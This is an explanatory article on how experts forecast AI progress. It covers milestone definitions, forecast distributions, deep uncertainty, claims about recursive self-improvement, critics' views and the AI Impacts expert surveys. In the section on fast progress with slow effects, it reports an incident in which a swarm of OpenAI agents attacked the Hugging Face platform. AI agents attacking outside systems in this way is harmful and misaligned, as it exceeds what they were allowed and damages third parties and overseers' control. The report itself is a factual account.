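# How experts forecast the pace of AI progress: high expectations and deep uncertainty

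## What a forecast of AI progress says

A forecast of AI progress estimates when AI systems will reach some level of ability or have some effect on the economy and society. Current estimates differ widely. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, said that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). That spring, a large panel of AI experts had given 2050 as its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

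The two forecasts are about different milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher would work inside an AI company, and the term covers only AI research. The panel's AGI would be a product on sale that outperforms professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. This difference accounts for some of the 23 years between the two dates. Working out how much requires separating each forecast into its parts: the milestone, a probability distribution over the dates when it might arrive, and the conditions under which the forecaster means those dates to hold.

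### The milestone

AGI has no agreed definition, so a forecast date for it means little unless the forecaster defines the term. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The panellists forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists. A footnote to the same results instead refers to the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Others use a much lower standard. According to the philosopher Toby Ord in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an article in *Nature* argued in February 2026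 that existing AI already counted as AGI. Ord disagrees but accepts that the question is now debatable.

Many forecasters avoid the word and define their own milestones. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's simulation of how AI might take over AI research, sets out milestones that progress from coding to research to all cognitive work. The broadest label in use is transformative AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, traces the label to Holden Karnofsky. In 2016, he compared the change such AI would bring to the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

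| Milestone | Who uses it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | AI can replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Lifland and colleagues | Roughly, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
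| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional across non-physical work, at limited cost |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | AI Impacts surveys | Every occupation could be fully automated |
| Transformative AI | Many writers, as an umbrella term | AI changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did |

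The same label can also mean different things in different publications. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a Superhuman AI Researcher had to do the job of the best human researcher 30 times faster and with 30 times as many agents; the group now explains the term using the choice between humans and AIs given in the table. HLMI also has two meanings. The AI Impacts wording, which Forethought quotes, covers every task, while an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the name for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. If two publications give different dates for a milestone, they may be defining it differently.

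Forecasts may also refer to different stages of progress. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that past delays between stages will hold for AI.

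Differences in definition explain only part of the spread. Of the AI Futures Project's milestones, TED-AI is much closer to the panel's AGI than SAR is, and Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's experts give AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 if it arrives before 2100 at all, or about 20% without that condition. So even when the milestones are more closely matched, the forecasts differ by well over a decade. Timing may explain some of the remaining gap, because the panel answered in April and May, months before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts. But Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

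### The conditions

Lifland and colleagues' date is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition matters because they also urge AI companies to pause or slow down. If the companies did so, and 2027 passed without a Superhuman AI Researcher, that would not count against the forecast.

The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional in a different way, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone with exactly those views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%) and would have an unconditional median between 2050 and 2065. Newspaper summaries can easily omit a condition like this, which makes forecasters look more bullish than they are.

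Forecasts also depend on conditions that are easy to leave unstated. Sarma and colleagues say they largely assume that investment and technical improvement will continue on roughly their present course. They note that a credit squeeze, a public backlash or a technical plateau could end it.

### The distribution over dates

A forecast is essentially a curve that spreads probability over possible dates, though people usually quote a single number from it. The **median** is the date that the event is equally likely to come before or after. The **mode** is the single most likely date, where the curve peaks. An **interval** is a range of dates that holds a stated share of the probability. An 80% interval usually runs from the 10th percentile, the date with a one in ten chance that the event comes sooner, to the 90th. The median and the mode coincide on a symmetrical curve with one peak, but curves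 for AI milestones are lopsided because a future event cannot happen before today and may happen very late.

The mode, median and mean of a forecast can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster believes the waiting time for some milestone is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. She puts the median at 6 years and the 90th percentile at 40, which determines the rest of the distribution. The standard deviation of the bell curve, σ, is ln(40/6) divided by 1.28, or about 1.48. The mode of the waiting time is 6 × exp(−σ²), or about 0.7 years, and the mean, its probability-weighted average, is 6 × exp(σ²/2), or about 18 years.

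| Invented forecast | Wait from the end of 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.7 years | around September 2027 |
| 10th percentile | 0.9 years | late 2027 |
| Median | 6 years | end of 2032 |
| Mean | 18 years | end of 2044 |
| 90th percentile | 40 years | end of 2066 |

The curve peaks in 2027, but she gives the milestone only a 7% chance of arriving by that peak. She gives it a 32% chance of arriving in the next three years and a 21% chance of taking more than twenty. Without changing her mind, she can tell one journalist that it could come next year (2027 has an 11% chance) and another that it may take decades, so one headline could say 2027 and the other 2044.

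Real forecasts have this lopsided shape, with a long tail of later dates. Ord's essay, published in March 2026, reproduces the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, held at the time for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Eli Lifland's forecast for an automated coder, in the AI Futures Project post of December 2025, was even more lopsided, with a 10th percentile in mid-2027, a median in mid-2032 and a 90th percentile in 2085. Both men have since moved to earlier dates.

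Ord argues that a substantial part of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar probability curves. Those who worry about catastrophe talk about the early years, when the stakes are high and there has been little preparation, while more conservative people talk about the later years because most of the probability lies there. He also points out that academics may mean a named year as a median, while most people hear a deadline. Many media outlets misread *AI 2027* in this way, reporting it as a sharp prediction, although by the time it was being written Kokotajlo saw 2027 as an early illustrative case and thought the event would more likely than not come later.

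A forecast with a wide curve is hard to refute, so forecasters have to be judged over many forecasts. **Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% should occur. Checking this requires many resolved questions, and there are not yet enough about AGI. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They add that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

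### Speed, outcome and confidence

"Optimism about AI" can mean expecting fast progress, expecting good results, or being sure of either. Here it means expecting fast progress. A person can easily expect that without expecting good results or being sure of the forecast.

Forecasters with the earliest dates are often the most afraid, but expecting faster progress does not consistently go with either fear or hope. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* collected reactions to the AI Futures Project's November update from the people who wrote it. Lifland was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months, and Kokotajlo described himself as "scared, sad, and angry". The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median forecast for AGI is 2050, are more optimistic, and 57.5% of them expect AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect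 on the United States over the next 20 years. Among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, the figure is 69.8%, although their median for AGI is slightly earlier, at 2047. Members of the public expected slower progress than either group on the institute's question about software tasks, yet only 42.0% of them expected a positive effect.

Forecasters who expect similar speed can also differ greatly in how sure they are. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. A year later Kokotajlo, whom people usually put in the same camp, gave a comparable milestone only even odds by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan should work whether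 or not one arrives that year.

### Doubt, disagreement and deep uncertainty

A wide range of dates can come from disagreement among forecasters or from each forecaster's own uncertainty, and a chart of forecasts may not show which. Suppose five of ten forecasters are certain of 2028 and the other five are certain of 2060. Averaging their views gives even odds to each year, a position none of them holds. If all ten instead held the invented curve above, they would agree completely but each would be very unsure. New evidence might quickly bring the first group together by proving half of it wrong, but the second group would need evidence that does not yet exist to become more certain.

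AI forecasters disagree with one another, and each is also very uncertain. Ord compares the 2023 probability curves of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil for the year when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The medians were far apart, but each curve was broad and the three overlapped a good deal. He suggests that mixing the three would be a reasonable choice, which gives a curve broader than a typical one of them. His own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

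Whether any such curve deserves trust is a separate question. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. A car insurer faces risk because records of millions of drivers show how often accidents happen, and two competent actuaries will arrive at similar figures. Researchers on long-term policy use the more specific term **deep uncertainty** for the second case. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right conceptual models, the probability distributions for the key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes.

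AI forecasting has all of these gaps. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that improving its simulation had moved its median forecast for full coding automation later by roughly three to five years, and that these modelling changes had shifted its views more than new evidence had. It also said that only some of the simulation's inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still act differently because their values lead them to weigh security against innovation differently.

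In the invented example, lowering the 90th percentile from 40 years to 20 while keeping the median at 6 moves the peak from September 2027 to the middle of 2029. It also reduces the chance of arrival within three years from 32% to 23%, and the chance of a wait beyond twenty years from about 21% to 10%. An actuary could choose between 20 and 40 by looking at records, but there are no such records for a technology that has never existed, so the forecaster has to use her judgement. Others can still see from her curve precisely what she believes and compare it with their own beliefs, but the precision of her numbers doesn't make them as reliable as those in an accident table.

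*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, an early work in this field by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, proposed that planners facing deep uncertainty look for near-term actions that work well across a vast range of plausible futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. Ord warns that planners can't assume an outcome will happen just because experts find it credible. For example, a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it will stay quiet.

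## How experts describe the pace of AI development

Experts disagree about how fast AI is developing now and about when it will reach particular milestones. Much of this disagreement arises because they measure different things. The head of an AI company may look at how much of the company's research is done by its AI systems, while a sceptic may look at how often those systems need help or how many ordinary firms use them. The central question is whether AI now speeds up AI research enough for each advance to speed up the next.

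### Inside the AI companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer. He attributes the change mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which people in the field call **recursive self-improvement** (RSI). The argument is that AI systems write code and run experiments for the company that makes them, so the company finishes a better system sooner, and that system does even more of the work.

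This claim is stronger than the one he made in January. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Lockwood excerpts in online notes, Amodei described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities and said AI might be one to two years from building its successor on its own. A smooth increase can have a constant growth rate, but by September he was saying that the rate itself had risen. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

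In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei measures progress partly by how much code AI writes. He says AI models took only four years to go from struggling to write a single coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is a big change, but the share of code written by AI can't rise above 100%, and it doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, bases his forecasts on results that outsiders can't see. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that early results in mid-2023 gave him confidence that OpenAI could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in a chain of thought. According to the OpenAI forum thread *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, internal results lead him to expect strongly that AI can keep improving at its present speed until it reaches recursive self-improvement.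 If development stays on its current path, he thinks the next few years will probably bring jumps in ability at least as large as recent ones. He would prefer a different path and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI*, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

OpenAI published some of its measurements on the same day in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company reports that it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time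 was less than the humans' working time. The median researcher made modest use of AI at the start of the year but was now using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers.

OpenAI's 3.1 figure counts the time agents spend running, though Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes it as three days' work by agents for every day's work by human researchers. One agent per researcher, running round the clock, would add up to three workdays a day even if its work was useless. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal part of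 what the agents produce.

The best reply to the company leaders is that more activity doesn't bring equally faster progress, and OpenAI accepts this. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do take up a larger share of the researchers' time and limit how fast the whole project can go. Suppose that writing code takes 60% of the time needed to build a new model, and agents make it ten times faster. The project then takes 46% of the original time (the other 40%, plus a tenth of 60%), so it runs about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant coding would only make it 2.5 times as fast. For a larger speedup, AI would have to take over other work, such as choosing which ideas to test, or the company would need more computing power for its experiments.

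Both companies admit some doubt. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. When it announced the 2028 target in 2025, the speaker quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* called the target "plausible". Lawfare, a law and policy publication, quotes Amodei as saying that no one can predict the future with complete confidence.

### An explosion that may or may not come

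If AI did all of the research, progress might become far faster than anything the companies now report. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good called this possibility an **intelligence explosion**, in which smarter machines become quicker at making themselves smarter. A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki, Jack Clark and others treats such an explosion as plausible but unsettled. The group includes both academic pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, such as Hinton and Bengio, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

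The causal argument depends on AI replacing research labour rather than just assisting it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, says that AI able to do this would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or even months. Training a human researcher takes decades, but a company can copy an AI researcher onto as many chips as it can buy.

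In *Import AI 455*, a May issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) says that the end-to-end automation of AI research will happen in our time. He calls this a "reluctant view" and says he doesn't know how to wrap his head around it. He is much less sure of what comes afterwards, calling it a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton expects AI to close the gap with Albert Einstein, perhaps not in the next few years but within about 20.

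People who hold this view use more than one measure of pace, and a small error in any of them could matter a great deal. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that slight differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can lead to very different dates. The best reply comes from researchers who have tried to estimate how strong the loop would have to be and how strong it is now.

### A loop that may be too weak

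Using AI to improve AI doesn't necessarily lead to explosive growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the mathematics of the most explosive cases. He emphasises the **generation time**, which is the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build. Ability can reach infinity at a finite date, which he calls singular growth, only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

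An invented example shows why "rapidly" matters. Suppose that each generation doubles AI's ability and that the first takes 12 months. If every later generation also takes 12 months, growth is exponential. If each takes half as long as the one before, the times are 12, 6, 3 and so on, which add up to 24 months, so ability would double infinitely many times within two years. But if the second, third and fourth generations take a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the generation time still approaches zero, but the total time grows without limit, so ability never becomes infinite.

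| Months since the start | Doublings if each generation takes 12 months | Doublings if generation *n* takes 12/*n* months | Doublings if each generation takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 2 | 3 | no limit |
| 36 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 60 | 5 | 82 | no limit |

Growth in the 12/*n* column is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, and Ord thinks people have neglected this class of growth. Even this growth would soon meet practical limits, because the 82nd generation would have to take less than five days. Training and testing a model takes time, which sets a minimum generation time and rules out singular growth. Progress could still be extremely fast before generation times reached that minimum.

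In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the current feedback loop, in which AI helps improve AI, would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but he also expects each further gain to take more effort and money.

His preferred measure is the length of task that an AI completes without help. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time at a task length of about 15 minutes, and the results for July were close to the average since January. By contrast, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. In November, Naam's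 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put the task length for 80% success at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

Part of this gap arises because METR measures its tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer would need. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the specific area might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold, which is less than two doublings. If the task length inside AI companies were doubling every few months, as it does in the METR trend, the remaining gap would close within a year or so.

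Naam's case therefore depends on whether AI is getting better at this real work. He and OpenAI describe the same data differently. OpenAI says that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, while Naam sees little change in the length of task that agents can reliably finish alone. OpenAI also found that researchers gave agents more complex work as the year went on. If tasks of the same expected length became harder in other ways, agents could have improved even if their success rate stayed flat.

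Naam writes "I could be wrong" and adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually, now sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control very soon.

### Abilities that present systems may lack

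Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Andrej Karpathy have each argued that today's methods lack something general intelligence needs. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that a system that learns by predicting text doesn't develop a good enough model of the physical world to plan its actions. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks handle unfamiliar situations badly and need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because AI agents couldn't keep learning from experience.

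Marcus is considerably more pessimistic than Karpathy. In The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, Marcus dismisses the story in *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Karpathy thinks researchers can solve the remaining problems, and he described his estimate of a decade as a feeling based on long experience in the field. His estimate points to about 2035, 15 years earlier than the median date of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, although he was not using their definition of AGI.

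These critics judge progress by which failures persist, so higher benchmark scores don't necessarily resolve their objections. A system could improve on every test and still be unable to learn from its own mistakes. Some of the weaknesses they describe remain. Naam, who expects rapid progress, wrote in September 2026 that even the most powerful models need far more training data than people do, have trouble learning reliably from ongoing experience and fail at some tasks that people find simple.

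The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that such gaps may close quickly. The economics blog Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes him as saying that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel expects a similar leap in AI research because he thinks it rewards the same persistence and has many easy discoveries left. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, adds that the main methods used to improve AI in early 2025 have all kept working.

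Whether mathematics is a good guide depends on how easily an AI can check its own work. Naam explains that in formal mathematics, a machine can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. AI research also allows some automatic checking because experiments produce scores, but experiments use scarce computing power, and someone still has to judge whether a score measures anything useful. OpenAI says that people still decide which ideas and results to pursue.

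LeCun and Marcus could also be right about human-like intelligence but wrong about the pace of AI research. An AI company wouldn't need a system that understands the physical world as a person does in order to automate much of its coding and many of its experiments. If a system without that understanding could then help find the missing methods, the gap LeCun describes might not last long.

### Fast progress with slow effects

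The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's abilities are improving but expect its effects on society to take decades. Their paper "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Much like Sarma and colleagues, they distinguish between advances in AI methods, useful products and the adoption of those products. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, for example, has to test it, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are most dangerous. They also expect many people to move into directing and checking AI systems.

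They measure pace by how quickly people put AI to use, and adoption data supports them so far. The US Census Bureau found that the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would take another four years and eight months for half of all firms to use AI. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then faster. A standard curve of this kind through the same two figures would reach half in about three years and four months. Two data points aren't enough to tell which path is more likely, but on either one, most firms still wouldn't be using AI a year from now.

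McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on profit had stayed flat at 37%. The surveys clearly cover different kinds of firm, since the share of firms whose profits are affected by AI can't exceed the share that use it. Neither figure shows how much each firm uses AI. A business with one occasional user can count the same as one that has reorganised all its work around AI, and a company whose profit impact triples can be counted the same way in both years.

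The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI companies can adopt their own products without waiting for others. OpenAI's researchers changed how they work within eight months, while most American firms still did not use AI. Slow adoption elsewhere would hold back the feedback loop only indirectly, for instance by reducing the revenue that pays for chips. Some of the dangers do not depend on adoption either. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 came from inside the company, and no customer had adopted them. Amodei gives the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

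Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people with different expectations won't soon agree about AI's future. They therefore recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, which could help even if their own forecast is wrong.

### Facts, definitions and use

Some of these disputes would shrink if people used words the same way. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes industry leaders who think AI has reached the singularity, the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development. By that definition, OpenAI's agents may already have passed it. Noahpinion uses the word as the novelist Vernor Vinge did, for AI that becomes godlike almost immediately after it crosses a threshold, and OpenAI's data shows nothing close to that.

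RSI has the same problem. Naam divides it into five types, from AI that makes human researchers more productive (Type 1) to a runaway loop that leads to superintelligence (Type 5). He finds real progress on the first two types and no clear evidence of the third. Amodei's statement that RSI is "starting to happen" could therefore be consistent with most of Naam's evidence. "AGI" is even less precise. After OpenAI released its latest model, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, The Straits Times reported. Huang and the expert panel, whose median forecast is 2050, may mean different things by the term, so neither claim refutes the other.

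Other disputes are about facts. Anthropic's models have been improving faster than before, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. But according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Naam notes that their analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI, so it doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate. METR's report relies on private data, so outsiders can't easily check that estimate.

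| Question | Kind of dispute | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Has RSI begun? | Mostly definition | Saying which tasks AI does without human help |
| How much does AI speed up AI research? | Fact | Comparing progress with growth in computing power and staff |
| Can present methods lead to general intelligence? | Fact and definition | Naming the missing abilities in advance and testing for them |
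| How soon will AI change the economy? | Step from capability to use | Tracking how much firms use AI and what they gain from it |

Progress on one of these questions may not answer another. For example, OpenAI could reach its March 2028 target while the share of companies reporting an effect on profit is still close to 37%.

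## Asking experts for dates: surveys and panels

A survey puts the same question to many people, whereas company leaders and prominent critics are a small and unusual group who each choose which milestone to discuss. The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, conducted it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute instead runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that has answered regular rounds of questions since the summer of 2025.

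### From a mailing list to a curve

AI Impacts invites every researcher it can reach who published in the previous year at certain leading venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. For the early surveys, these venues were two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, which brought the mailing list to about 20,000 people. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation gives the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that AI Impacts pays participants. This procedure finds people who know AI research well but doesn't select for skill at forecasting, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

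To keep the survey short, AI Impacts puts most questions to a random subset of respondents. In 2023, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was based on answers from 1,714 people, and the date for full automation of labour on answers from 774. For both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to think about when the technology becomes feasible, not when anyone adopts it.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the probability that the milestone arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for full automation of labour).

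Three points don't make a complete forecast, so the analysts fit a curve to them. They use the gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail of late dates. In 2023 the median answers to the fixed-probability question about HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with a shape parameter of 1.5 and a median of 20 years fits them closely, reaching 10% after 4.9 years and 90% after 53. The analysts can then use the curve to find a probability for any year, including years the respondent never considered.

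Finally, the analysts average the curves by taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each year. For example, if one of two respondents gives a probability of 10% for 2040 and the other gives 70%, the combined curve is at 40% that year. AI Impacts publishes the year in which the combined curve crosses 50%, which may be a date that no respondent gave.

### What the analysts' choices change

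Tom Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers to find out how much these steps matter. Replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three of a respondent's answers exactly barely changed the combined result, even though some of the gamma fits were very poor. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

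The method of combining the curves matters much more. Suppose five people put the chance of some milestone by 2060 at 0%, 0%, 5%, 90% and 100%. The mean is 39% and the median is 5%. The answers about full automation of labour were split in a similar way. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so an average in the middle is close to few respondents' answers.

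He prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. It combines 1% and 10% into about 3.2%, and 0.1% and 10% into about 1.0%, while the ordinary mean is close to 5% in both cases. The extra weight would make sense if respondents who write 0.1% really mean it. He couldn't use this method here because many of the curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such value can push the result to 0% or 100%.

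| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 (2116 as published) | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 80% date in the bottom row is earlier than in either row above it because the median does not depend on how low the doubters' probabilities are. With the mean, a minority who think full automation may never come can keep the curve below 80% for eight centuries. Pooling two sets of answers could not produce the earlier date by itself, since the pooled curve would lie between the other two.

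Adamczewski's most useful change is to show how far the respondents disagree. The narrow band around the average curve in earlier charts showed only how precisely a large sample had measured the average. A band that held 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. Even the middle half of respondents put the chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

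### The dates since 2016

AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, which makes the surveys more useful for following changes in opinion than for fixing a date.

| Survey | People analysed | 50% date for HLMI | Wait for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
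| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

The two dates for 2022 come from the same survey. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 2059, and Grace and colleagues later gave 2060. Both put the wait at 37 years, so the difference is probably due to rounding. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site that covered the results when AI Impacts published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

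The forecast date for HLMI moved by a year or two between 2016 and 2022, then by about 13 years in a single year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. AI Impacts also added venues to its mailing list that year, but respondents from those venues had views similar to those from the original two. Grace and colleagues tested the shift among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and found that it was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = .0001).

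The same researchers changed their near-term forecasts much less. In 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts asked about the same 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a simple program from a specification. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of them moved later. Of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 now had later dates than in 2016. Researchers had therefore come to expect machines to do everything much sooner, even though their dates for many individual tasks were, if anything, later than in 2016. They may have come to expect progress to speed up after the easier tasks. Or forecasts for several decades away may change more easily because they rest on less evidence.

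AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the respondents hadn't seen any of the AI systems released in the 21 months between. A more recent poll suggests much earlier dates but uses a much easier milestone. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% of respondents said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Altogether, 66% put it within five years. HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people at every task, so we can't use the poll to estimate how far the 2042 date would have moved.

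### Two questions that should have one answer

In the 2024 survey, respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation of labour only by 2098. This 56-year gap was smaller than in the earlier surveys, where it ranged from 69 to about 105 years. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but the 2023 data rules out some possible explanations and weakens others.

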